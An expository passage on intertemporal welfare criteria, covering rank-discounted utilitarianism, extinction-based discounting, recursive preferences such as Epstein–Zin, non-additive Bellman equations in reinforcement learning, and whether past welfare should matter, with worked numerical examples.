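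The criterion also depends on the order of counting. Generations can be ordered by date, but dates don't fully order individual people, because several live at once. *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber, 2022) reorders the people in the alternating streams to give (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …). The first stream's lead in the running total now grows without limit. A different order gives the second stream the growing lead, although nobody's welfare has changed. We can remove this arbitrariness by requiring a verdict to hold for every order, but then the criterion can no longer compare these two streams, which adds to the pairs it leaves unranked.

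### Averages and limits

The long-run average fills many of these gaps. Under this criterion, a stream's value is the limit of its average welfare per period, which is 0.5 for both alternating streams. Adding a period at the start does not change the limit, so the criterion is stationary, but for the same reason no finite stretch affects a stream's value. A thousand years of famine followed by an endless stream of 1s has the same average as an endless stream of 1s. A planner that maximised this average could postpone famine relief for a thousand years, and then for another thousand, without lowering the average.

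Graciela Chichilnisky's criterion, from 1996, adds a concern for the limit to an ordinary discounted sum. For streams that settle down, it gives the value

(1 − k) × D + k × L

where D is the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ, L is the level that welfare approaches in the long run, and k is a weight between 0 and 1. It satisfies continuity and strong Pareto, and the present does not dictate. But generations still count unequally because of D, and the criterion is not stationary.

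It can also leave a planner with no best plan. Suppose a house gives its occupants welfare of 6 in every period. A repair would reduce this to 0 for one period, then raise it to 7 permanently. Let γ and k both be 0.5.

| When the planner repairs the house | Change in D | Change in L | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −2.50 | +1 | −0.75 |
| After 2 periods | −0.63 | +1 | +0.19 |
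| After 10 periods | −0.002 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying the repair by another period is always better, as long as the repair eventually happens. A planner that decides afresh in each period will therefore keep putting it off, never do it, and lose the gain.

Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra find the same problem in Ramsey's growth model, where the criterion has no best plan. Every generation may follow the ordinary discounted plan, since none can affect the limit by itself. A better outcome is possible if each generation keeps the capital stock above a certain level as long as all its predecessors have, and all later generations revert to the discounted plan if one fails. Alternatively, the planner could stay time consistent by changing its weights. The criterion in effect combines a planner that discounts with one that does not, and the weight on the first would shrink over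 time until only the limit matters.

### Ranks instead of dates

Rawls's complaint about saving suggests another approach. Discounting protects the present generation from making sacrifices for richer descendants, but it does so by penalising them for being later. Zuber and Asheim propose penalising them for being richer. Their rank-discounted utilitarianism sorts the generations from worst off to best off and then takes a discounted sum:

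u(x₍₁₎) + βu(x₍₂₎) + β²u(x₍₃₎) + …

Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest welfare level in the stream, x₍₂₎ is the next lowest, and β is a factor below 1. If each generation is at least as well off as the one before, ranking them by welfare puts them in date order, so the formula gives the ordinary discounted sum. If a later generation is worse off than the present one, the later generation gets more weight.

This makes a large difference to the discount rate a planner applies to consumption. For an ordinary discounted sum, the rate is roughly δ + ηg, where δ is the pure discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Suppose δ is 1.5% and η is 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year, both approaches give a rate of 3.5%. If consumption instead falls by 1% a year for a century, then jumps permanently above today's level, the ordinary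 sum gives a rate of 0.5% during that century. Rank-discounting gives −2.5%, because each generation ranks below the one before, which reverses the sign of δ. Zuber and Asheim therefore think that a planner averse to inequality should favour gradual climate policy if later generations will be richer anyway, and very strong action if climate change will make them poorer.

This result comes from applying Koopmans's postulates only to streams that never fall. A planner might prefer (1, 4, 5, 5, …) to (2, 2, 5, 5, …), because the first two generations are the worst off in either case. But if every later generation has 2, raising the second generation to 4 makes the best-off generation richer at the expense of the poorest, and the planner might then prefer (2, 2, 2, 2, …) to (1, 4, 2, 2, …). Independent Present forbids holding both preferences. Rank-discounting allows it, because in (1, 4, 2,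 2, …) infinitely many generations are poorer than the one with 4, which therefore gets no weight.

That last feature has a serious drawback. In both alternating streams, infinitely many generations have 0, so the generations with 1 don't affect the ranking. The criterion ranks the two streams as equal, which a neutral planner may like, but it also ranks them as equal to a stream of only 0s.

The cause is strong anonymity, which requires indifference to every reshuffling, including those that move infinitely many generations. Zuber and Asheim give a striking example:

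(1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …) and (1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …).

Every generation is better off in the first stream. But the two streams contain the same numbers in a different order, so a planner that accepts strong anonymity must be indifferent between them. *Strong anonymity and infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2011) questions whether strong anonymity is appropriate when generations follow one another in a sequence. It offers a modified criterion that satisfies only finite anonymity and is incomplete.

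Rank-discounting also gives up stationarity except on streams that never fall. Zuber and Asheim show that this does no harm in two standard growth models, where the best plan never lets welfare fall and no later generation wants to change it. In Ramsey's model, the planner follows the ordinary discounted plan if capital is scarce and holds welfare constant if capital is abundant. But Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra point out that other plans are stable too. If each generation expects its successors to run capital down towards zero, nothing it does can raise the lowest levels in the stream. All its choices then look equally bad, so it has no reason to preserve capital either.

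More recent work accepts strong anonymity for a different reason. A policy may change how many people each generation contains and who they are, so we cannot match the people in one stream with those in another, and it makes no sense to ask who gains. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber sort people from the worst off upwards, as in rank-discounting, and drop anyone with infinitely many people below them. They then add up the differences between the sorted streams without discounting.

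For example, suppose the two streams are (0, 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …) and (z, 1, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …), where z is negative. Only the first two people differ, so a plain sum ranks the first stream higher when z + 1 is below 0. When the second stream is sorted, the person at 1 drops out and everyone after z moves up a place. The differences between the two sorted streams in those places add up to 1, so the new criterion ranks the streams the same way as the plain sum.

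It gives no ranking when the total depends on the order in which we add the differences, so it too is incomplete. The later article, *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* (2025), applies the criterion to Ramsey's model and gets a plan that is both efficient and sustainable. The criterion may therefore be complete enough for the problems economists usually study. *Discounting and Inequality* (Nesje and Piacquadio, 2026) characterises all the criteria that let a planner choose its attitude to time separately from its attitude to inequality, whereas rank-discounting deliberately ties the two together.

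### Extinction as a shared reason to discount

A neutral planner can avoid most of these problems if humanity will not last forever. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that humanity goes extinct, so the expected number of years left is 1/0.001, or 1,000. A planner that maximises expected total welfare will then use the yearly survival probability, 0.999, as its discount factor. The Stern Review of climate change used a pure discount rate of 0.1% for a similar reason.

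Everyone who lives still counts equally. A person born in 1,000 years gets a weight of 0.37 today only because that is the chance that anyone will be alive then. On the alternating streams, x is worth 500.25 and y 499.75. The planner prefers x by half a unit because each beneficiary in y comes a year later than the corresponding one in x and is slightly less likely to exist.

Extinction would affect Alice and Bob alike, so the discount factor is the same for both. If the planner disregards their impatience, it can simultaneously be stationary, time consistent and Paretian in the sense of expected lifetime totals. This is probably the strongest argument for a single discounted sum, though it supports a much lower discount rate than most people would choose for themselves.

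This depends on the risk never fading away. If the annual hazard starts at 0.1% but halves every century, the hazards of all future centuries add up to about 0.2. The chance of surviving forever is then e^(−0.2), or 82%, so the expected total is infinite again and the earlier problems return.

People also disagree about the hazard. Suppose Alice thinks it is 0.1% a year and Bob thinks it is 1%. If the planner gives each of them a separate discount factor, it recreates the disagreement that the theorems rely on, and trades between the two become bets on when the world will end. The planner can use its own estimate instead, but it has to average the survival probabilities rather than the hazards. If it thinks the two hazards are equally likely, the expected number of years is the average of 1,000 and 100, or 550, and the chance of surviving 500 years is 31%. Averaging the hazards to get 0.55%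 would wrongly give 182 years and 6%. The planner should also update its estimate as the years pass without disaster, or it will reverse its plans like the citizens who extracted their oil early.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate can make the total infinite again. If every hazard between 0 and 1% a year is equally likely, the chance of surviving t years is about 100/t for large t. That chance goes to zero, but its sum over all years is infinite because the very low hazards keep contributing. To get a finite total, a planner would have to rule out hazards close to zero or treat them as very unlikely.

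A planner whose own choices affect the hazard can't treat the discount factor as fixed. If h(s, a) is the chance of extinction this year when the planner takes action a in state s, and extinction is worth 0, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + (1 − h(s, a)) × V(s′) ].

Suppose welfare is 1 a year and the usual hazard is 0.1%, so that expected future welfare is about 1,000. In an unusually dangerous year, an action that lowers that year's chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 1% of 1,000, or ten years of everyone's welfare. If the designer had fixed the factor at 0.999, the planner's calculation would have left out this benefit. The factor in the equation varies with the state and the action, but everyone still shares it, so Pitis's contradiction doesn't arise.

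A new difficulty arises when the planner can affect how long humanity survives. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare in every period can then change decisions, which it never does in an ordinary discounted sum. Suppose a policy lowers welfare by 0.5 a year and halves the hazard to 0.05%, which doubles the expected number of years from 1,000 to 2,000. If welfare is otherwise 1 a year, the planner is indifferent, since 0.5 × 2,000 equals 1 × 1,000. If we call the same standard of living 11 instead of 1, the total is 10.5 × 2,000 = 21,000 with the policy and 11,000 without it, so the planner prefers the policy.

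The zero point therefore has to represent a specific level of welfare. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber describe a proposal by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, in which an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above a critical level. If the planner sets that level at today's standard of living, more years at the same standard add no value. If it sets the level far below, its plans will require the present generation to give up a great deal to make those years more likely.

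## The case for recursive preferences

A planner that maximises expected total welfare considers the risks in each period but ignores how the risks in different periods are connected. Suppose Alice will live for two periods, and her welfare in each can be 1 or 0. In both of these lotteries, a fair coin decides between two lives:

- Lottery A: (1, 1) or (0, 0)
- Lottery B: (1, 0) or (0, 1)

Both lotteries give Alice a 50% chance of a good first period and a 50% chance of a good second one. An additive planner therefore values them equally, at 1 without discounting and at (1 + γ)/2 with a discount factor of γ. But lottery A may leave her with no good period, and many people would rather have B. Economists call this preference correlation aversion. If Alice has it, no discount factor will make an additive planner reflect that preference.

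### Correlation aversion in experiments

In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (2016), Andersen, Harrison and colleagues offered lotteries of this kind to a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. One option paid either two large amounts or two small ones, and the other always paid one of each. In one version the large amount was 3,850 kroner and the small one was 100. The same people also chose between immediate lotteries and between payments at different dates, which let the researchers estimate risk aversion, discounting and correlation aversion together.

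In Andersen and colleagues' model, people maximise the expected value of S^(1−η)/(1−η), where S is the discounted sum of utilities. Preferences are additive when η = 0, but the study estimated η at 0.32. The model's typical person would give up 1,522 kroner of an expected total of 3,950 to avoid an even chance of two large payments or two small ones. With the same utility function and η = 0, that person would give up 910 kroner. When the researchers set η to 0 and re-estimated the whole model, the estimated discount rate fell from 11.4% to 7.7% a year. A designer who infers people's discount rates from their choices could therefore get the rates wrong by assuming additive preferences.

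Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured preferences without choosing a formula for them. They asked 256 students in Rotterdam how much money today was as good as receiving a lottery twice, at dates between four and 23 weeks apart. Each time, the lottery paid €5 or €10 with equal probability. The second payment could be the same as the first, the opposite (€10 after €5, or €5 after €10), or independent of it. On average, the students valued opposite payments more than matching ones. The difference was 6% to 8% of the value they placed on independent payments.

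Individual students differed a lot, which the averages don't show. Over a third were neutral between matching and opposite payments in at least two of the three time frames, and 12% to 17% preferred matching ones. Most students also felt differently about moving from matching to independent payments than about moving from independent to opposite ones. No expected-utility model allows this, even a non-additive one. *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (Lanier, Miao and colleagues, 2022) also found strong evidence of correlation aversion, using a revealed-preference method.

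However, subjects in these experiments chose between payments of money, not levels of welfare. A student who can save will treat €10 today and €5 in four weeks as roughly €15 to spend when she likes. She may then prefer a certain €15 to an even chance of €10 or €20 because extra money is worth less to her as she gets richer, even if her welfare adds up over time. Andersen and colleagues assume that their subjects could not borrow or save to shift the payments over time. The results are good evidence against adding up the values of separate payments, but weaker evidence against adding up welfare.

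Correlation aversion can also come from non-recursive preferences. For example, Alice is correlation averse if she maximises the expected value of S^0.68, but then her willingness to take a risk in period 1 will generally depend on how period 0 went. Recursive preferences can make her correlation averse without this dependence on history.

### Three recursive forms

Under Koopmans's aggregator W, a stream's value depends on the present period and on the value of everything after it. There are several ways to make W non-additive and extend it to risk.

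Hirofumi Uzawa proposed in 1968 that people's discount rates depend on how well off they are. In discrete periods, his idea becomes

V = u(c₀) + β(c₀) × V′

where c₀ is consumption in period 0, V′ is the value of everything afterwards, and the discount factor β(c₀) falls as c₀ rises. Suppose Alice's factor is 0.7 in a good period and 0.9 in a bad one. Then (1, 1) is worth 1.7, (0, 0) is worth 0, (1, 0) is worth 1 and (0, 1) is worth 0.9. Lottery A has an expected value of 0.85 and lottery B has one of 0.95, so she prefers B.

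If Alice instead became more patient when she was well off, she would prefer A. Uzawa's form can therefore explain correlation aversion only if prosperity makes people impatient. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the example of someone who discounts heavily because he can't pay the rent.

Uzawa's form is compatible with expected utility. It is a case of the formula that Pitis derived from the VNM axioms and time consistency, in which the discount factor can vary with the action. David Kreps and Evan Porteus went further in 1978, with

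V_t = W(c_t, E[V_{t+1}])

where E is the expected value. If W is a straight line in its second argument, this reduces to Uzawa's form. If W curves upwards, the planner prefers to learn the outcome early even when it can do nothing with the information. Early news lets it average the values of W, whereas late news makes it apply W to an average, which gives a lower number.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin built on this in 1989 with a formula that has separate parameters for risk and for variation over time. Apart from a term for changing tastes, *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (2026) writes it as

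V_t = [ (1 − β)c_t^(1−ρ) + β(E[V_{t+1}^(1−γ)])^((1−ρ)/(1−γ)) ]^(1/(1−ρ))

Here β is the discount parameter, ρ measures dislike of uneven consumption over time, and γ now measures dislike of risk. If ρ = γ, the planner ranks options by an ordinary expected discounted sum. An additive planner therefore dislikes risk and predictable ups and downs in consumption to the same degree.

This example uses a household with two periods and β = ½, so both periods have equal weight. For each prospect, the table shows the constant consumption level that the household would find equally good.

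| Prospect | Additive, ρ = γ = ½ | Additive, ρ = γ = 2 | Epstein–Zin, ρ = ½, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now and 9 later, for certain | 4 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Coin toss: 9 in both periods or 1 in both | 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Coin toss: 9 then 1, or 1 then 9 | 4 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 4 now, then a coin toss between 1 and 9 | 4 | 2.48 | 2.79 |

To get the last entry, we first find the certain amount that is as good as the coin toss, which economists call its certainty equivalent. With γ = 2, this is 1/(½ × 1 + ½ × 1/9) = 1.8. We then combine it with the 4 using ρ = ½, which gives (½√4 + ½√1.8)² = 2.79.

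The second and third rows show the two lotteries from the start of the section, with 9 and 1 in place of 1 and 0. Both additive planners are indifferent between them. The Epstein–Zin planner prefers the one that guarantees a good period, although it is much less averse to predictable variation than the second additive planner.

This planner also prefers to learn outcomes early. Suppose the household will consume 4 in periods 0 and 1, and either 1 or 9 in period 2. The prospect is worth 3.65 if the planner learns the result in period 1 and 3.37 if it learns it in period 2. The planner would give up about 7.6% of consumption in every period to learn the result early, even if it could not change its plans. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that recursive utility can separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to variation over time only by making the timing of news matter, and they regard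 the size of this premium as an empirical question. Rohde and Yu told half their students the outcomes at the end of the session and made the other half wait until the payments. The timing made almost no difference to the students' valuations, though the stakes were small.

### Choosing what is worse in every case

A more serious objection is that an Epstein–Zin planner can choose an option that it ranks as worse in every outcome. In the last row, the household gets 4 now and then either 1 or 9. Suppose it can put aside 0.5 now but will get only 0.24 back.

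| Value of the stream | Without saving | With saving |
|---|---|---|
| If period 1 brings the low amount | 2.25 | 2.23 |
| If period 1 brings the high amount | 6.25 | 6.03 |
| Before the coin toss | 2.792 | 2.805 |

The household saves, even though it could work out in advance that it would prefer not to have saved, whichever result occurs. It saves because it judges the risky period with γ = 2, which makes an extra 0.24 after a bad result very valuable, but judges the sacrifice with ρ = ½.

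It violates monotonicity, which requires the planner to prefer one option to another if it gives a better stream in every possible state of the world. One could defend the household by saying that it saves for peace of mind. But if peace of mind matters to Alice, the planner can include it in her welfare in period 0, rather than having to infer it from a conflict between two parameters. A planner that acts for others would also have trouble explaining to them why it made a choice that was bound to turn out worse.

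Antoine Bommier, Asen Kochov and François Le Grand characterised the recursive preferences that satisfy monotonicity in 2017. They include Uzawa's form and "risk-sensitive" preferences, which value a stream at

V_t = u(c_t) − (β/k) log E[e^(−kV_{t+1})]

where k measures aversion to risk in the value of the future. If we add the same number to V_{t+1} in every state, the logarithmic term changes by exactly that number times β. The planner therefore applies the same trade-off between present and future with risk as without it. With u(c) = √c and β = k = 1, the household values the original prospect at 3.57 and saving at 3.54, so it does not save. Epstein and Zin's formula has this property only when ρ = γ, which is the additive case, or when ρ = 1, which turns it into a risk-sensitive one.

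Risk-sensitive preferences keep most of the advantages. They let the planner control risk and variation separately, and they favour lottery B over lottery A. However, they attach some value to early news unless β is 1.

### Serving people with recursive preferences

Each of these forms is history independent. When period 1 arrives, Alice applies the same formula to the remaining periods, regardless of what she consumed in period 0. A planner that served only Alice could adopt her preferences without tracking her past consumption.

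This changes when the planner also serves Bob. By Zuber's theorem about separate streams, if Alice's and Bob's recursive preferences are not additive, a time-consistent planner that respects the Pareto condition must have preferences that depend on history, even though Alice's and Bob's do not.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the Uzawa preferences above, with a discount factor of 0.7 in a good period and 0.9 in a bad one, and the planner starts with equal weights. Alice has a good period 0 and Bob has a bad one. In period 1 the planner can give 1 unit of welfare to Alice or 0.8 to Bob. From period 0, these are worth 0.7 and 0.72, so the plan is to help Bob. If Bob had had the good period and Alice the bad one, the values would be 0.9 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob, and the plan would be to help Alice. A planner with no record of period 0 that used equal weights would help Alice in either case.

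The two people have identical preferences, so this problem is broader than the one for additive preferences, which arose only when people had different discount factors. Knowing the date is no longer enough to determine the weights, because the weights after one period depend on who had the good period.

Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey worked out in 1984 how to plan for such people. As Alcalá describes their method, the welfare weights become part of the state, alongside the stock of capital. If person i's aggregator is W_i and U′_i is the value of that person's future, the weights on an efficient plan follow the rule

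next weight on i ∝ current weight on i × ∂W_i/∂U′_i

where the last term is the amount by which a small improvement in person i's future raises that person's value today. For additive preferences it is the person's discount factor, which gives the weight-updating rule of Millner and Heal. For Uzawa's preferences it is β(c_i), so the planner multiplies the weight by 0.7 after a good period and by 0.9 after a bad one. For other recursive preferences it can also depend on how good the future looks.

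The planner can store promises instead of weights. Suppose it has promised Bob a stream worth 3. If it gives him a good period now, it must leave him with a future worth (3 − 1)/0.7 = 2.86. If it gives him a bad period, the future must be worth 3/0.9 = 3.33, which is the most it can deliver, since an endless run of good periods is worth 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33. In each period, the planner does the best it can for Alice while keeping its promise to Bob, then records the new promise, which is all it needs to remember about his past.

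If people discount more heavily when they are well off, the weight on whoever is doing well falls, so these weights need not drift towards the most patient person. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9 − 0.2c and Bob's is 0.95 − 0.2c, where c is each person's own consumption. The factors are equal when Bob consumes 0.25 more than Alice, and the weights then stop changing. With constant factors of 0.9 and 0.95, Alice's weight would have shrunk almost to zero. But this result depends on the same doubtful assumption that people are more impatient when they are better off.

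Tam, Ghossoub and Pesenti (2026), in *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies*, call it myopic to judge a plan's efficiency only by people's preferences at the start. In their model, each person evaluates risks recursively and, at date 0, cares only about the total received over all dates. The date-0 test therefore can't distinguish a plan that pays Alice early from one that pays her late, although the two leave her with different risks in between. Tam and colleagues require efficiency at every date, and find the plans that qualify by working backwards from the last date. This requirement suits contracts that people can renegotiate, but it gives the planner more conditions to satisfy.

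### When people don't maximise expected utility

Another obstacle arises when people do not know the odds. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considers a large class of preferences, including those of people who judge each option by the worst of several probability distributions because they don't trust any single one. He assumes that both the individuals and the planner satisfy monotonicity, and that they follow the independence axiom when the probabilities are known. He also assumes that people's tastes vary enough that, for each person, there are two options between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. A planner can then satisfy the strong Pareto condition only if everyone maximises expected utility with the same probabilities.

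A small example shows the conflict. Alice and Bob both think the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and each judges an option by the worst probability in that range. A bet gives Alice 1 unit of welfare if it rains and Bob 1 unit if it doesn't. Each values the bet at 0.3, so both would rather have 0.4 for certain. But a planner that adds up their welfare gets 1 from the bet whether or not it rains, and only 0.8 from the certain option. Monotonicity requires the planner to choose the bet, while Pareto requires it to choose the certain option.

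The example has only one period, and Alice and Bob agree about everything except who should win. Adding more periods would not remove the conflict. Zuber mentions several ways to resolve it, such as restricting the Pareto condition or dropping monotonicity. Dropping monotonicity would let the planner choose the certain 0.4 because it is better for each person in advance, but he warns that this raises problems of time consistency. According to Alcalá, Bernard Dumas and colleagues found a way to aggregate Kreps–Porteus preferences, but only when everyone has the same aversion to risk.

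For a single prize that arrives at a random date, Mu and colleagues avoided dictatorship by averaging people's certainty equivalents. Their mathematics explains why this works. Let Φ(T) be the certain delay that someone finds as good as a random delay T. A stationary person does not change her ranking of two prizes when the same independent random delay D is added to both. Mu and colleagues show that Φ must then be additive, so Φ(T + D) = Φ(T) + Φ(D). If longer delays also count as worse, Φ must be a weighted average of functions of the form

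K_a(T) = (1/a) log E[e^(aT)]

together with their limits, which include the average, the shortest and the longest delay. They call these functions monotone additive statistics. Someone who maximises expected discounted utility at rate r uses K_a with a = −r. A weighted average of additive functions is still additive, so a planner that averages Alice's and Bob's certain delays stays stationary.

The same functions can describe people whom the standard theory can't. Suppose someone can either get a prize after one day for certain or take a gamble with a 99% chance of getting it immediately and a 1% chance of waiting 100 days. She may choose the certain day to avoid a long wait. But if the certain delay is 99 days and the gamble has a 1% chance of getting the prize immediately and a 99% chance of waiting 100 days, she may well gamble. With Φ = ½K₁ + ½K₋₁, the first gamble is as bad as a certain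 delay of 47.7 days and the second as bad as 52.3, so she makes these choices. Expected discounted utility predicts that she would gamble both times.

Mu and colleagues cite an experiment by Patrick DeJarnette and others in which only 2.9% of subjects chose the riskier delay in all five questions, while 84.7% chose it in some but not others. This weakens Mu and colleagues' solution a little, because their aggregation theorem assumes that everyone maximises expected discounted utility, so the planner it describes always prefers a random delay to a fixed delay equal to its average.

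### Bellman equations that don't add

Researchers in reinforcement learning have also replaced the sum in Bellman's equation. van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, studied a broad class of such equations, partly because they might describe natural behaviour better. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, give a general recipe. The designer leaves the rewards alone and chooses a summary of future rewards, a rule for updating it with one more reward, and a way to turn it into a value. For the discounted maximum, the rule is

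M = max(r, γM′)

where r is the current reward, γ is the discount factor again, and M′ is the discounted maximum of everything afterwards. For the mean, the summary consists of the number of rewards and their total.

The summary covers the future, so the agent does not have to add anything about the past to its state, but whether it can safely forget the past depends on the rule. If Alice judges her life by its worst period, a plan that makes her worst remaining period as good as possible is also best for her life as a whole. With the mean, the best plan can depend on past rewards. Suppose an agent can finish with a single reward of 6 or with three rewards of 5. The single reward has the higher mean by itself, and it is still better after an initial reward of 10 (8 against 6.25). After an initial reward of 0, the three rewards are better (3.75 against 3). Tang and colleagues define an optimal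 policy as one that is best from every state, and for the mean such a policy may not exist unless the state records earlier rewards.

They also give a condition under which the Bellman equation for a given policy has only one solution. The update must shrink the distance between any two estimates of the future by at least a fixed proportion. The discounted maximum meets this condition because its update multiplies differences by at most γ. Without discounting, the condition can fail. For an agent that receives a reward of 1 forever, the equation is M = max(1, M), and every number from 1 upwards solves it.

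Chance causes a further difficulty. An agent that cares about its best period prefers lottery B to lottery A, because the expected maximum is 1 for B and ½ for A. An agent that cares about its worst period prefers A, because the expected minimum is ½ for A and 0 for B. But if we first calculate the expected reward for each period, we get ½ every time in both lotteries, and the difference disappears. Tang and colleagues report that an early method for maximising the peak reward made this mistake. Their own framework tracks the whole probability distribution of the summary, but they leave for future work a full study of when learning converges.

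In the paper's experiments, changing how rewards were summarised changed behaviour a lot. In a simulated moon landing, an agent that maximised its worst reward descended cautiously, while one that maximised its discounted peak reward fired its engines aggressively and risked crashing. An agent with a penalty for variance stayed in flight until the mission ended, because landing and crashing both bring extreme rewards. In a test on investment portfolios, the paper's method achieved an average Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 1.12, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for the two alternatives. This is weak evidence that the method is better, because there were only five runs and the standard deviations were about 0.8 to 1.2, but it does show that an agent can train directly on such an objective.

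Epstein–Zin preferences are harder to learn from samples. Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, explain that an average of sampled future values is an unbiased estimate of their expected value, but a certainty equivalent calculated from samples is biased. In the household example, the certainty equivalent of 1 or 9 was 1.8. An agent that estimated it from a single sample would get 1 or 9, or 5 on average. With two samples it would still get 3.4 on average, so it would underrate the risk that these preferences are meant to capture. To address this, Peng and Guo train a separate neural network to estimate the certainty equivalent for each state and action. In most of their test problems, the remaining errors in the Bellman equation and the conditions for an optimal policy were between 0.0001 and 0.001.

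## Whether past welfare should affect present choices

A planner that serves people with recursive preferences has to keep track of who had good periods in the past. Past welfare might also matter for a simpler reason, which is that it affects how equal people's lifetime totals are. Suppose Ann had welfare of 10 in the first period and Ben had 0, and neither caused the difference. The planner now has an indivisible 10 units of welfare to give to one of them. Giving them to Ann would make the lifetime totals 20 for her and 0 for Ben, while giving them to Ben would make both totals 10.

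A planner that counts only future welfare is indifferent, even if it penalizes inequality, because either choice leaves one person with 10 from now on and the other with 0. A planner that adds up all past and future welfare is also indifferent, since the total is 20 either way. A planner that favors equality of welfare over whole lives chooses Ben.

### What nobody can change

The simplest argument for ignoring past welfare is that present choices can't change it. Someone who finishes a bad meal because she has already paid for it makes a mistake, since the money is gone whether she eats or not. Likewise, nothing the planner does now can change Ann's 10 or Ben's 0, so it should apparently ignore them.

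Past welfare cancels out when a planner compares sums, but a planner that compares whole lives must still account for it. If the choice is between lifetime totals of (20, 0) and (10, 10) for two people, the planner can't calculate those totals without information about the first period, even though it can't change what happened then. The argument for ignoring past welfare because it cancels out therefore assumes that the past and the future are separable, which is the point in dispute.

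A better argument concerns people whose lives are over. According to average utilitarianism, the best outcome has the highest average lifetime welfare among everyone who ever lives. Suppose a couple could have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 60. If everyone else averages 50, the child would raise the average. If archaeologists then discover that the ancient Egyptians lived so well that the average is really 70, the child would lower it, so the couple has a reason not to have the child. This seems absurd. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces the objection to a 1981 article by Jeff McMahan, and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit's 1984 book.

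An average that leaves out the past has a worse problem, because maximising it can require killing people who are less happy than others. In *Average Utilitarianisms* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka imagines a world in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person only 900. A planner that maximises average happiness from now on should kill this person, because his presence lowers the average at every future moment. A planner that maximises the average per life lived has no such reason, since killing him would only make his life worse and so lower the average.

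The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed a version of averaging meant to keep the welfare of ancient Egyptians from affecting present choices. It takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period and adds up these averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born at the same time does not make one life relevant to another. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason than we do to consider the Egyptians, whom she could never have reached.

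They also show that Grill's sum can go up when everyone becomes worse off. Suppose two people born in the first period have lifetime welfare of 10 and 6, and one born in the second has 2. The averages for the two periods are 8 and 2, which add up to 10. If the person with 6 is instead born in the second period, and everyone's lifetime welfare is 1 lower, the averages are 9 and 3, which add up to 12.

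### Independence of the dead

In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) state an axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, that prevents the welfare of people such as the ancient Egyptians from affecting present choices. It covers people whose lives are over by a certain date and who have the same date of birth, length of life and lifetime utility under two options. The planner's ranking of those options must not depend on how high these people's utilities were.

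This requirement is stronger than it looks, because although it mentions only the dead, together with Pareto indifference it covers everyone whom the choice does not affect. Suppose Cleo is alive and will have a lifetime utility of 50 under either of two options. Imagine two more options that are the same except that Cleo lived and died before anyone else was born, also with a lifetime utility of 50. Everyone is exactly as well off in each imagined option as in the corresponding real one, so by Pareto indifference the planner must rank the imagined pair in the same order as the real pair. Cleo's utility makes no difference to the ranking of the imagined pair, because she is dead in it, so it makes no difference to the ranking of the real pair either.

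Every group of unaffected people is now separable from the rest, and Gorman's theorem on overlapping separable sets applies again. For at least three people, and given continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto, Blackorby and colleagues prove that the planner must rank options by

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + g(u₃) + …

where u₁, u₂, u₃, … are lifetime utilities and g is some continuous, increasing function. They call this generalised utilitarianism. Ordinary utilitarianism is the case in which g leaves the utilities as they are.

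The sum is over lives rather than periods, which affects the choice between Ann and Ben. Suppose each person's lifetime utility is their total welfare across periods, and g is the square root. Giving the units to Ann is worth √20 + √0, or about 4.5, and giving them to Ben is worth √10 + √10, or about 6.3. The planner therefore chooses Ben because of what happened in the first period, even though it ignores the dead. We can agree that the Egyptians' welfare is irrelevant without accepting that Ben's past welfare is irrelevant too.

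The axiom does exclude some ways of caring about equality, such as weighting people by rank. With the weights behind the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, the worst off of three people counts five times, the middle one three times and the best off once. Suppose Ben's lifetime total is 4 and Ann's is 10, and the planner can add 1 to his or 2 to hers. If the third person died long ago with a total of 20, Ben's gain counts as 5 and Ann's as 6, so the planner helps Ann. If the third person died with a total of 0, the gains count as 3 and 2, so it helps Ben. The choice between two living people therefore depends on how well off a dead person was, which is the same problem the couple had with the Egyptians.

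One could also reject the step in which Cleo moves into the distant past. Tarsney and colleagues describe an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people who have some significant relationship, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. This egalitarian can ignore the dead and still care how well off Cleo is when she is a neighbour. But the egalitarian must then deny that moving Cleo leaves everything as good as before, and so give up Pareto indifference across dates of birth. That seems defensible, and Tarsney and colleagues accept that someone may find the Egyptian objection convincing without being committed to full separability.

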